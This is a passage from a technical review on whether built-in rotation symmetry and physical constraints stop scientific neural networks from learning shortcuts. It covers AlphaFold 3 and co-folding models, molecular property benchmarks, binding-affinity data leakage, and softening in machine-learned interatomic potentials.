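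Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, removed the frames, side-chain angles, penalties and all equivariant processing from this part of the system and applied random rotations and translations instead. One reason was that removing most of the complexity of the corresponding module in AlphaFold 2 had reduced accuracy only slightly. Another was that frames and side-chain angles are awkward to extend to molecules other than proteins.

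On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 structures of proteins with bound ligands, AlphaFold 3 greatly outperformed conventional docking programs. This shows that a leading system can do without exact rotation symmetry, but not that removing the symmetry improved accuracy, because AlphaFold 3 also introduced many other changes.

The new design makes some chemical errors. Many molecules are chiral, meaning they have left-handed and right-handed forms, and the two can have different effects in the body. In the PoseBusters tests, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions had the wrong chirality, even though the model received reference structures with the correct form as input and the researchers penalized chirality errors when choosing among candidate predictions. The model also sometimes places atoms on top of one another.

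Such errors can greatly affect a benchmark score. Goddard and Croll (2026) cite a white paper from Isomorphic Labs, which helped develop AlphaFold 3. In that paper, the model's success rate on ligands fell from 0.42 to 0.13 after predictions with wrong chirality, clashing atoms, or bad bond lengths and angles were removed.

Built-in rotation symmetry alone would not prevent the chirality errors, because no rotation turns a chiral molecule into its mirror image. A network that used only the distances between atoms would do worse, because those distances are the same in both forms. The errors are more likely due to the absence of the rules about chemical structure that AlphaFold 2 enforced.

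### Built-in symmetry that leaks

Image classifiers provide a different argument for the scale view: networks with a built-in symmetry may not have it in practice. Shifting an image should simply shift the internal features of a convolutional network. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested how well this holds. Their measure is

Lie derivative = d/dt [ T₋ₜ f(Tₜx) ] at t = 0

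Here Tₜ shifts an image by a distance t. The formula shifts the input slightly, shifts the output back, and measures how fast the result changes with t. Class scores have no position, so they don't need to be shifted back. The derivative is zero if the network respects the symmetry exactly. The researchers average the derivative's squared size over many images and can also trace the error to individual layers.

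Across 410 pretrained classifiers, more accurate models tended to be more equivariant by this measure. Among models of similar accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, which do not have translation symmetry built in, and some transformers did better than convolutional networks.

Gruver and colleagues attribute most of the error to aliasing, which happens when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the detail it has to represent. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between white and black, and a layer keeps every second pixel, so that the output is all white. Moving the row by one pixel turns the whole output black. Many convolutional networks shrink their internal images this way. The simple nonlinear functions between layers also cause aliasing, because they create detail too fine for the grid. Transformers have some of the same problems, but training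 can reduce the resulting errors in both kinds of network.

Blurring the features before shrinking them reduced a ResNet-50's error. Larger models, more data and better training procedures could reduce it further. One of these procedures relied heavily on Mixup and CutMix, which have no obvious connection to translation. In the UrbanCars tests, CutMix made networks rely more on the background, so a procedure that makes a network more symmetric could also strengthen a shortcut.

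Convolutional networks can also get position information from the edges of an image. Their layers usually surround an image with a border of zeros, called padding, so that the filter has inputs there. Suppose a filter adds up three neighbouring pixels in a row of ones. It outputs 3 in the middle of the row but 2 at either end, where one of its inputs is a zero. Each further layer can carry this signal one pixel inward, until a deep network can detect how far an object is from the border. This border effect, which explains the result in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, could let a convolutional network learn the location shortcut in the stars-and-moons task after all.

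Learned symmetry has limits. The classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on medical images unlike anything in their training data. This gap was about as large for convolutional networks as for transformers. On handwritten digits rotated to every angle, a pretrained transformer had an error rate of 1.14% after further training. Several networks designed for rotation symmetry did worse, but the best of them had an error rate of 0.68%. Gruver and colleagues still recommend explicit constraints where a symmetry must hold exactly, as it does for molecules.

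### Two scaling studies

If the scale view is right, the benefit of built-in symmetry should shrink as models and datasets grow. Two studies tested this and reached different conclusions.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares a standard transformer with one that has symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections built in. Both networks were given the positions of simulated solid objects at two moments as the objects fell and collided, and had to predict their positions at a third.

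With little data, the equivariant transformer was much better than the standard transformer. Data augmentation removed this advantage when the standard transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times, with new random transformations each time. With practically unlimited data, however, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the standard one at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

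Both networks followed a power law, in which error falls with the amount of computation C used for training:

error = F · C^(−γ)

The exponent γ determines how quickly extra computation reduces the error, and F sets the overall level of error. The exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. The equivariant network's advantage therefore stayed roughly constant. On the central estimates, the standard transformer would catch up at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. The data are also consistent with it never catching up.

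With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error and match the equivariant one. The equivariant model's advantage may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Models with equal counts differed by up to a factor of ten in training time, partly because their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

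Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a gap that widens with scale. They trained interatomic potentials on up to 34 million molecular structures. Their networks pass messages between nearby atoms, and differ in how they represent geometry:

| Network | Geometric features | Compute exponent | Increase in computation needed to halve the error |
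|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw positions of neighbours | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | High-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

A thousandfold increase in computation would cut the unconstrained network's error to 37% of its starting value and eSEN's to 6%. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they measured actual training time.

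They conclude that developers should not leave symmetry for the model to discover. Their results support this for the networks they tested, but symmetry can't explain the whole pattern. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotation symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Going from no symmetry to EGNN raises the exponent only from 0.142 to 0.173. Much of the improvement seems to come from how richly a network describes the arrangement of atoms. GemNet-OC uses only invariant features but processes four atoms at once. Raising the maximum angular order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also increased its exponent.

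A symmetry penalty did not produce the same benefit. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added a loss on five randomly rotated copies of each structure, so each training step took six times as much computation. The compute exponent stayed the same. If the penalty had no other effect, the extra computation per step would leave the error nearly 30% higher for the same total computation.

Augmentation helped in one setting. The unconstrained network began to overfit when trained for 100 passes over 1% of the data, and augmentation restored the original exponent of about 0.14. Augmentation did not raise the exponent any further, so eSEN's lead kept growing.

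The studies also differ on how much larger models help. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, the exponent for the number of parameters was 0.909 for the standard transformer and 0.348 for the equivariant one, so added parameters helped the standard transformer more. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the opposite, with exponents of 0.28 for the unconstrained network and between 0.39 and 0.82 for the others.

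Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the tasks are not directly comparable. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their task might be unusual because their equivariant transformer can represent free movement and gravity with very few parameters. On this account, it does well while small and then has to learn the harder problem of detecting collisions. Their fitted curves are consistent with this. At 100,000 parameters, the error due to limited model size is about seven times as large for the standard transformer as for the equivariant one, and at roughly 3 million parameters the two are equal.

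The scaling method may also matter. Brehmer and colleagues made their transformers deeper and wider together, whereas Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fixed the depth and increased only the width. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network got worse with added depth, so it may not be representative of unconstrained models in general. They chose it because the ordinary transformers they tried to scale up for this task were unstable.

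### Unconstrained transformers for molecules

Other groups have successfully trained transformers on atoms. In the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), the links between an atom and its neighbours attend to one another, and the model learns rotation symmetry from augmented data. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* reports that PET can be more accurate and faster than constrained models when trained on large datasets, although it often needs more passes through the data. This conflicts with a simple reading of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's results and suggests that the choice of unconstrained network matters a good deal.

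PET's remaining symmetry error is usually smaller than its other errors. Domina and colleagues calculated the ratio of symmetry error to total error for each test structure, and the median was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for stresses. In a simulation, users can rotate the structure at random at each time step, which stops small orientation errors from building up in one direction.

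Some symmetries proved much harder to learn than others. Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a quantity that changes sign when a molecule is replaced by its mirror image. The error barely moved for about 120 passes through the data and then fell steeply. On a harder target, with angular order 8, PET made no progress in 2,000 passes and ended up predicting zero. It succeeded once the researchers added input features of angular order 4 or above, so in this case the unconstrained model needed some geometry put back in.

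Increasing a model's size reduces its symmetry error, but may not make it negligible. Abbott and colleagues increased PET from 2.8 million to 64.9 million parameters, and its accuracy and equivariance improved on nearly every target. For the finest angular details of the electron density, the symmetry error fell by a factor of three to four. The rest of the error fell almost as much, so the symmetry error was still at least half as large as the rest. Averaging N separately trained models reduces the symmetry error by a factor of about √N, but each prediction takes nearly N times as much computation.

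*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) takes an intermediate approach. Its model, TransIP, pairs an ordinary transformer with a network that learns how the internal features should change when a molecule rotates. An extra training objective rewards features that follow this rule. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only one simple symmetry penalty and leave open whether other kinds would scale better.

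Abbott and colleagues also examined whether imperfect symmetry causes PET's worst mistakes. They used PET to predict the infrared and Raman spectra of 7,184 molecules, which show how the molecules absorb and scatter light. The average match with the reference spectra was at least 0.994 out of 1. The failures occurred mainly among kinds of molecule that were rare in the training data. One such group, the triaryl phosphines, appeared only once in 1.66 million training structures.

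The poorly predicted spectra also depended much more on a molecule's orientation than the others. If this were the cause of the errors, averaging the predictions over many orientations should have fixed them. Among the worst-matching spectra, averaging clearly improved only one, raising its match with the reference from 0.89 to 0.96. For another molecule, the match ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation, yet the averaged spectrum was no closer to the reference. Abbott and colleagues conclude that broken symmetry is probably a symptom of chemistry the model has not learned well.

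This is evidence that exact symmetry would not make such a model reliable on unfamiliar molecules. It isn't conclusive, because averaging a trained model can achieve less than building the symmetry in before training, as in the toy example with cats and dogs.

### Low error and the choice of cues

Neither scaling study shows which cues its models use. Brehmer and colleagues tested on scenes from the same kind of simulation as the training data, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on 27,000 held-out structures from the same molecular dataset. Shortcuts still work on such data, so a higher exponent could mean that a network learns either chemistry or the dataset's peculiarities more efficiently. To tell which, the researchers would have to change individual cues and repeat the measurements at several scales.

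Proponents of scale can use augmentation to counter shortcuts that depend on orientation, though not rotation-invariant ones. But this doesn't quite leave symmetry to the data, since a developer who rotates the training examples is supplying the symmetry, just as one who builds it into the network is.

A model can have low error on familiar data and still fail at the task it was built for. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, prove this for interatomic potentials, which can have tiny errors in energy and force but produce badly wrong simulations. Their construction adds a false low-energy region where the real system almost never goes. Test data contain almost no structures from that region, so the average error hardly changes, but a simulation that starts there can stay trapped for a time that grows exponentially with the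 number of atoms. In one example, a crystal that should vibrate at 6.25 terahertz vibrates at 12.5. Under further assumptions, they prove that models with exact symmetry can also settle into the wrong distribution of structures. These are worst cases, and the proofs do not imply that any existing potential fails this way.

AlphaFold 3's score on PoseBusters has a similar limitation. Abramson and colleagues trained the version they tested only on structures released before October 2019, which excluded the test structures. But they kept test proteins that resemble training proteins, so the model could have scored well partly by reproducing similar complexes from its training data. Experiments that mutate the binding site test this possibility more directly.

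## Do symmetric models of molecules still rely on memorised patterns?

Chemistry is the fairest test of whether built-in invariances prevent shortcut learning, because the symmetry is exact and known. If stopping a model from using orientation pushes it towards the intended features, models with built-in rotational symmetry should perform better than others on unfamiliar molecules, proteins and materials.

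### Molecules with extreme properties

Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on ten molecular properties in *BOOM*. Eight of the properties come from QM9, and the other two, density and heat of formation, come from a set of about 10,000 molecules that chemists have made. For each property, the researchers estimated how common each value was and kept the molecules with the rarest values for a shifted test. In QM9 these were the rarest 10%, mostly molecules with very high or very low values. For the ordinary test, they used a random sample of the remaining molecules. The design imitates the search for new molecules, in which chemists want one that outperforms all those they already have.

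Models with rotation symmetry had the lowest errors. GotenNet came first on seven of the ten shifted tests, MACE on two and EGNN on one, and all three are equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections. But even GotenNet's error was about three times as high on the shifted tests as on the ordinary ones, averaged over the ten properties:

| Property | Shifted error ÷ ordinary error | Fit among extreme molecules (R²) |
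|---|---|---|
| Zero-point vibrational energy | 1.2 | 0.999 |
| Spatial extent of the electrons | 1.4 | 0.998 |
| Heat capacity | 1.5 | 0.990 |
| HOMO energy | 2.4 | 0.151 |
| HOMO–LUMO gap | 2.6 | 0.026 |
| Heat of formation | 2.9 | 0.946 |
| LUMO energy | 3.0 | 0.335 |
| Polarizability | 3.3 | 0.772 |
| Density | 5.1 | 0.947 |
| Dipole moment | 6.8 | 0.111 |

The last column measures how well the predictions follow the true values within the high and low extremes, with 1 being a perfect fit. HOMO is the highest occupied electron orbital and LUMO is the lowest empty one. No model did well on their energies, the gap between them or the dipole moment. Antoniuk and colleagues suggest this is because none of the models explicitly represents a molecule's electrons.

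Some of GotenNet's successes may have little to do with rotation symmetry. Heat capacity, for example, tends to grow with the number of atoms. A network that adds up a contribution from each atom can predict values beyond its training range just by summing more contributions.

Most of the models that failed correctly identified extreme molecules but predicted values for them near the edge of the training range. Antoniuk and colleagues attribute this to shortcut features. That is possible, but a model that relies on the intended feature could also be wrong about values absent from its training data.

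BOOM includes three small networks that share a basic design and have a little over 200,000 parameters each. TGNN uses only the atoms and their bonds, IGNN also uses the distances between atoms, and EGNN uses the atoms' positions and processes them equivariantly. EGNN had a lower error than TGNN on all ten ordinary tests, but on only five of the ten shifted ones. For heat capacity, EGNN's error was lower than TGNN's on ordinary molecules (0.27 against 0.38) but higher on extreme ones (2.08 against 0.63).

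Access to geometry helped on familiar molecules but often hurt on extreme ones, even in a network that handled rotations correctly. One possible explanation is that EGNN learned shortcuts from the distances between atoms, which do not change under rotation, but it could also have overfitted in some other way.

We can't determine from BOOM what the symmetry itself contributed, because every model that takes coordinates as input has the symmetry built in, and the benchmark includes no unconstrained network given the same coordinates. TGNN doesn't use coordinates, and neither do the language models, which take each molecule as a string of text. None of the 15 models could therefore have exploited the way QM9's molecules are aligned.

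The benchmark provides better evidence about pretraining, which the scale view relies on. Antoniuk and colleagues compared three language models, pretrained to fill in missing pieces of molecular text strings, with versions that had not been pretrained. Pretraining cut the ordinary error by 12% to 35% but hardly changed the shifted error. For two of the models, it made the fit among extreme molecules markedly worse.

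Pretraining a network called Chemprop on one QM9 property reduced its error under distribution shift on a second property if the two were strongly correlated, but increased it if the correlation was below 0.35. Adding some extreme molecules to Chemprop's training data also improved its predictions for seven of the eight QM9 properties. Architecture matters even in models that don't use geometry, since ModernBERT, a newer language model, ranked second to GotenNet on zero-point energy.

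### Mutated binding sites

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the joint structure of a protein and a ligand from the protein's amino-acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) disrupts the binding site to test whether such models have learned how the two molecules interact.

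They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, and changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. In one version, they replaced all 11 with glycine, which has almost no side chain, removing most of what holds ATP in place. In another, they used phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling rings fill the pocket. In a third, they swapped each amino acid for one with a very different size and polarity.

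AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all predicted the right binding mode for the normal protein and the same binding mode after the glycine swap. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, some models shifted ATP a little, but RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it entirely inside the pocket. Several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

Masters and colleagues also ran physical simulations, which gave a 61% probability of finding ATP in the pocket for the normal protein, 42% after the glycine swap, and zero for the other two mutants. The glycine result is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it first appears, because ATP might still bind there, but the simulations don't support that explanation for the other two mutants.

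The researchers then applied the same mutations to 285 complexes from CASF-2016, a standard benchmark, using only AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, 78% had the correct pose for the normal protein. After the mutations, between 42% and 52% still had that pose, depending on the type of mutation. AlphaFold 3 changed its predictions in many cases, but it kept more than half of the poses that the mutations should have disrupted.

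The ligand ATP is negatively charged and sits in a positively charged pocket. When the researchers replaced its phosphates with groups carrying up to three positive charges, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 barely moved it.

In another test, Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks its hydrogen bonds. Chai-1 placed the sugar outside the binding site after the first methyl group was added, and they count this as the expected response. But their own simulation gave glucose an 81% probability of staying bound with one methyl group and 6% with two, so Chai-1 may have overestimated the effect of the first.

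The insensitivity to mutations likely arises because co-folding models also receive an alignment of related protein sequences. A search for relatives of the mutant will probably return the same proteins as before, so much of the input stays the same when the binding site changes.

Rotation symmetry has little effect on this kind of shortcut. Sequences and chemical formulas have no orientation, so a network can associate a protein family with a pose whether or not its layers are equivariant. Of the four models, only RoseTTAFold All-Atom has equivariant layers, which update atom positions. AlphaFold 3 dropped them, and Chai-1 and Boltz-1 follow its design closely. RoseTTAFold All-Atom was no more sensitive to the mutations than the other models. Its error for ATP even fell slightly after the glycine swap, from 2.2 to 2.0 Å.

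That result covers only one equivariant model and one protein. The researchers also tested MEK1, a protein complex that none of the models had seen in training. RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced the ligand even in the normal protein, so its results on the mutants are uninformative. The other three models again kept the ligand in nearly the same pose through every mutation.

The four models also differ in training data, architecture and the number of candidate structures they generate. Any of these differences could hide a benefit of symmetry or make one appear where there is none. To isolate the effect of symmetry, someone would have to train two versions of the same co-folding model on the same data, one with equivariant layers and one without.

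### Familiar and unfamiliar poses

Mutants are artificial, and drug designers care more about real complexes that a model has not seen. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 of these in a benchmark called Runs N' Poses. All became public after September 2021, the training cutoff for the tested models. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data, based on how closely the pockets matched and how much the ligands overlapped in shape and chemistry.

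AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix all became more accurate as this similarity increased. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29% of 90 ligands from the least familiar group, while three other recent models succeeded on 16% to 28%.

Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar complexes were just harder by using a conventional docking program, which searches for the ligand position with the best physical score. Given the protein's correct shape, the program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex, adjusting it slightly to avoid clashes. On familiar complexes, this crude method came close to AlphaFold 3 when judged by the ligand's position alone.

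The models usually found the right pocket even in unfamiliar cases, but they made errors in how they placed the ligand in it. Similarity to the training data also helps explain AlphaFold 3's score on PoseBusters, where 87% of the complexes score above 50 out of 100 on that measure.

Boltz-1x is a version of Boltz-1 that applies physics-inspired forces while it generates a structure. These forces fixed most of the overlapping atoms and wrong chirality, but the model's accuracy still depended as much as before on similarity to its training data. The constraint therefore corrected the errors it was designed for without reducing memorisation.

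Exact rotation symmetry does not seem to prevent memorisation either. *Pearl* (2025) describes a co-folding model that generates structures with a rotation-equivariant module. In a handful of case studies, Pearl found the correct pose for three ligands that Boltz-2 got wrong. For two others, both models put the ligand in a pocket that is more common in the training data. The paper links such failures to memorisation. These hand-picked cases show that the problem occurs in an equivariant model, but not how often.

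DiffDock-L, which also uses equivariant layers, receives the protein's structure and only has to place the ligand. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) tested it on 50 proteins from large families and 50 that were the only member of their family in PDBbind, a database of complexes with measured binding strengths. DiffDock-L succeeded on 54% of the first group and 18% of the second. The docking program smina, which had not learned from these families, also did worse on the second group, with 62% against 86%. Harder targets could therefore explain around two-thirds of DiffDock-L's gap, and the rest is consistent with memorisation. The gap for SigmaDock, which assembles a ligand from rigid fragments, was only about five points larger than smina's, so a learned method need not depend much on familiar families.

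In a more controlled experiment, the same study compared Boltz-2 with and without an alignment of related sequences. For proteins with no relatives in PDBbind, the success rate was 2% without the alignment and 46% with it. For proteins from large families, it was 66% in both cases. Part of what looks like memorisation is therefore a lack of information about unfamiliar proteins. However, the alignment probably changes little when someone mutates a binding site, so it can help the model with new proteins but hinder its response to mutations.

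Some prospective tests appear to contradict the memorisation account. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2025) used unpublished structures of Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true positions, Boltz-2 placed 52% and a docking program 41%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy did not depend on how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data. The published version, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, leaves out structures in which part of the ligand was hard to see. AlphaFold 3 put 92% of the remaining ligands in the right part of the pocket.

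These results show that co-folding models can handle new ligands in a known pocket. They are weaker evidence for new pockets, because structures of Mac1 with up to 326 other ligands were already public before the models' training data ended. Kim and colleagues also compared ligands by their chemical formulas. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this method can miss pairs of molecules whose formulas look different but that sit in similar pockets in similar poses.

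A detail of the Mac1 results also counts against a physical explanation. A loop of the protein had swung open in 20 of the crystal structures, and AlphaFold 3 did not predict the open loop in any of them. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong, which should be difficult for a model that derives the pose from physical contacts.

AlphaFold 3 also struggled to tell which molecules bind at all. Kim and colleagues tested how well its confidence scores separated binders from non-binders among candidate molecules for three other proteins. Its AUCs were 0.61, 0.56 and 0.46, compared with 0.77, 0.79 and about 0.71 for docking. Earlier docking runs had selected these candidates, which may have favoured docking.

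*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of human GPCRs, a large class of drug targets. The GPCRs came from families absent from the model's training data. The model's top prediction was within 2.5 Å of the true pose in 37% of cases. Accuracy again had no clear relation to similarity, this time measured by protein sequence and ligand formula.

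Other details of this study do suggest memorisation. Boltz-1x often placed ligands in the receptor's main pocket when they actually bind elsewhere on the receptor. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contain so many ligands in that pocket. Boltz-2 did better overall, but mostly on the 73 complexes that were in its training data. On the other 180, the two versions did not differ significantly. Most of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells the physics-based software they recommend for correcting such errors.

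*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of which poses a model favours. It examines the whole range of poses that a co-folding model can produce for a complex, including rare ones. In three complexes from Runs N' Poses, the model favoured poses that resembled its training data. In one of them, the familiar pose was also correct, so the paper concludes that memorisation and correctness cannot be separated there.

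Memorisation can be useful. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* found that AlphaFold 3 outperformed all 30 participating laboratories in a blind test of drug-like molecules, and that the laboratories' best predictions came from methods that explicitly copy known structures. Relying on a memorised pattern becomes a shortcut only when a new complex does not follow that pattern.

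### Affinity from half of the complex

Models that predict binding affinity, or how strongly a ligand binds to a protein, can neglect one of the two molecules, much as the networks trained on the DUD-E data ignored the protein.

A model given the full three-dimensional complex of protein and ligand can still rely on memorised patterns. *From Proteins to Ligands* cites experiments by Volkov and colleagues in which models given the contacts between protein and ligand did not clearly outperform models given only the ligand or only the protein. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* calls this shortcut learning and attributes it to the overlap between PDBbind's training and test data.

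Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* that 49% of the complexes in the CASF benchmarks had a close match in PDBbind, with a similar protein, ligand, pose and affinity. To see how well copying could work, they wrote a program that predicts a complex's affinity by averaging those of the five training complexes with the most similar ligands. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured values, although it ignores the protein and involves no training.

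The researchers then removed the close matches, along with many near-duplicates within the training data, to make a dataset called CleanSplit. The copying program's correlation fell to 0.63. When they retrained two published models on CleanSplit, Pafnucy's performance dropped from among the best on the benchmark to almost the level of the copying program, while GenScore's dropped much less.

The prevention view predicts a difference in this direction. Pafnucy is a convolutional network that reads the complex as a three-dimensional grid, so its output can change when the complex rotates. GenScore uses distances between the two molecules, which rotation does not change. But the models differ in many other ways, and Graber and colleagues did not test whether symmetry caused the difference.

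The graph network GEMS kept its high accuracy on CleanSplit and failed when its developers removed the protein from its input. They take this as a sign that GEMS understands protein-ligand interactions. The failure shows that GEMS uses the protein, but a model could use the protein just to recognise its family. The overlap filter removed only 4% of the training complexes, so it probably left in many complexes of the same proteins with other ligands.

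Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues show how much a model can achieve by recognising protein families. They trained a simple model on proteins alone, so it had to predict the same affinity for every ligand of a given protein. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.64 with measured affinities on a random split, but the correlation dropped to between 0.25 and 0.33 when they held out whole protein families.

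They then measured how accuracy depends on family size for Nesso-1, a recent co-folding model that predicts affinity. Its correlation was 0.45 higher for proteins with more than 300 family members in PDBbind than for proteins with none. A simple model that had never trained on the test family showed no such increase, so the larger families do not seem inherently easier. On families with five or fewer members, the simple model had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.32 for Nesso-1.

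Family size is an imperfect proxy because nobody outside the company knows exactly what Nesso-1 trained on. All three researchers also work for a startup in the field. But the comparison with a model that can't recognise the family is a good control, and the result held when they changed how they defined a family.

Molecular weight alone also predicts affinity about as well as some models do. For 643 compounds tested against a viral enzyme, ranking by weight gave a correlation of 0.47 with measured affinity, compared with 0.49 for Nesso-1 and 0.40 for Boltz-2. On a standard benchmark with unfamiliar proteins, weight gave a correlation of 0.44, matching or beating many published models. The best geometric network reached 0.73, so some of these networks have learned much more than weight. It is unclear whether the others have, because none of the published results includes a comparison with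 weight.

Rotation invariance removes none of these cues, so developers have tried to make them less useful or to hide them. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) reorganised the PDBBind database so that similar proteins and ligands do not appear in both training and test data. They retrained four scoring methods on the reorganised data and collected a new test set from structures published since 2020.

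Hiding the cues from a model goes further than cleaning the data. Benjamin Brown's 2025 model for ranking ligands by affinity receives only information about how pairs of protein and ligand atoms interact at different distances, not the structure of either molecule alone. Brown reported that it held its accuracy better than conventional networks did on protein superfamilies it had not trained on. Its built-in restriction is preventive and targets the actual shortcut. However, larger ligands usually make more contacts, so such a model could still recover some information about weight.

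### Potentials that are too soft

Interatomic potentials allow a different test, because researchers can compare their predictions with quantum calculations for any arrangement of atoms. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, three potentials that cover most of the periodic table. All three have rotation symmetry built in and compute forces from the energy.

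The training data came mostly from calculations that let a crystal settle into its most stable shape, so the atoms were close to their resting positions, where forces are small. Deng and colleagues tested the potentials on arrangements further from rest, such as surfaces, crystals with missing atoms, and ions moving between sites. The potentials consistently underestimated the energies and forces.

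A spring shows what is going wrong. If x is an atom's distance from its resting position and k is the stiffness of the spring, then

energy = ½kx², force = −kx, vibration frequency ∝ √k

Suppose a model learns a stiffness of 0.8k when the true stiffness is k. It still finds the correct resting position and makes only small errors near it. Further out, its energies and forces are 20% too low. Its vibrations are also about 11% too slow. Deng and colleagues call this softening and measured it by plotting predicted forces against those from quantum calculations. A slope below 1 means the potential is too soft.

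The slope was below 1 for more than 90% of 1,000 compounds that were not in the training data. Predicted vibrations were too slow in more than 90% of 229 materials. For 470 paths along which magnesium ions move through crystals, the average error in the energy barrier was 0.30 eV for MACE, 0.39 eV for CHGNet and 0.49 eV for M3GNet. MACE uses equivariant internal features, while the other two use invariant ones. It had the smallest barrier error but still showed the same bias.

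Rotation symmetry can't correct this bias. If E(Rx) = E(x) for every rotation R, then 0.8E(Rx) = 0.8E(x), so the softened energy is as symmetric as the true one. The softened energy's forces are still its negative gradient, so building in energy conservation wouldn't help either.

Changing the training data reduces the softening. Deng and colleagues found that a simple correction based on one extra quantum calculation for a material removed much of it, which would not happen if the errors were random. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) describes a large dataset with many structures far from equilibrium. Potentials trained on it were less soft across all the architectures tested, and further training on relaxation data brought some of the softening back. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) still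 calls the underlying physical reasons unknown, but the OMat24 results strongly suggest that the choice of data is a large part of the cause.

Softening may just come from the potentials extrapolating from too narrow a range. It isn't clearly a shortcut, since nobody has identified a cue that they use in place of the right one. *UniFFBench* (2025), which compares potentials with experimental measurements, reports errors that look more like the result of learned patterns. Errors in bond lengths vary with how often each pair of elements appears in the training data, and they are low for every element bonded to oxygen.

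The reference data also contain an artefact because they combine two quantum methods, one for most materials and a modified one for certain metals combined with oxygen or fluorine. The two methods put energies on different scales, so a potential has to learn to switch between them when oxygen or fluorine comes near such a metal. The presence of an oxygen atom therefore predicts the label partly because of this choice of method.

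*UniFFBench* also warns that a potential can have accurate forces but completely wrong force gradients, which determine how stiff a material is. A developer who checks only energies and forces on familiar structures would miss this error, even in a symmetric potential.

### Left in place or relocated?

In all four tasks, exact symmetry removes errors that depend on orientation. The remaining errors come from cues and gaps in the data that rotation does not affect: familiar protein families and poses, heavy ligands, and crystals near equilibrium.

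The evidence suggests that rotation symmetry mostly leaves a model's other shortcuts unchanged. There is little sign that symmetric models rely on these cues more than unconstrained ones do, and co-folding models with and without equivariant layers make similar mistakes. EGNN's poor results on extreme molecules come closest to showing a shortcut moving elsewhere, but there the researchers added geometric information rather than removing information about orientation.

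## Do built-in physical laws make models learn the right dynamics?

Rotation symmetry leaves most of the shortcuts in molecular data in place, but laws of motion constrain a model much more. They leave a network fewer wrong ways to fit its training data, so they might help it learn the intended features.

Researchers can better judge whether built-in physical laws make a model learn the right dynamics by checking whether those laws change the quantities the network uses, or improve its accuracy on data that differs from its training data. As with symmetry, low error on data similar to the training data isn't enough to tell.

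### Hamiltonian networks

In mechanics, the Hamiltonian H gives a system's energy as a function of its positions q and momenta p. It also determines how the system moves:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

A Hamiltonian neural network outputs a single number, H, and computes the motion from the slopes of H. By the chain rule, its energy can't change along the predicted path:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

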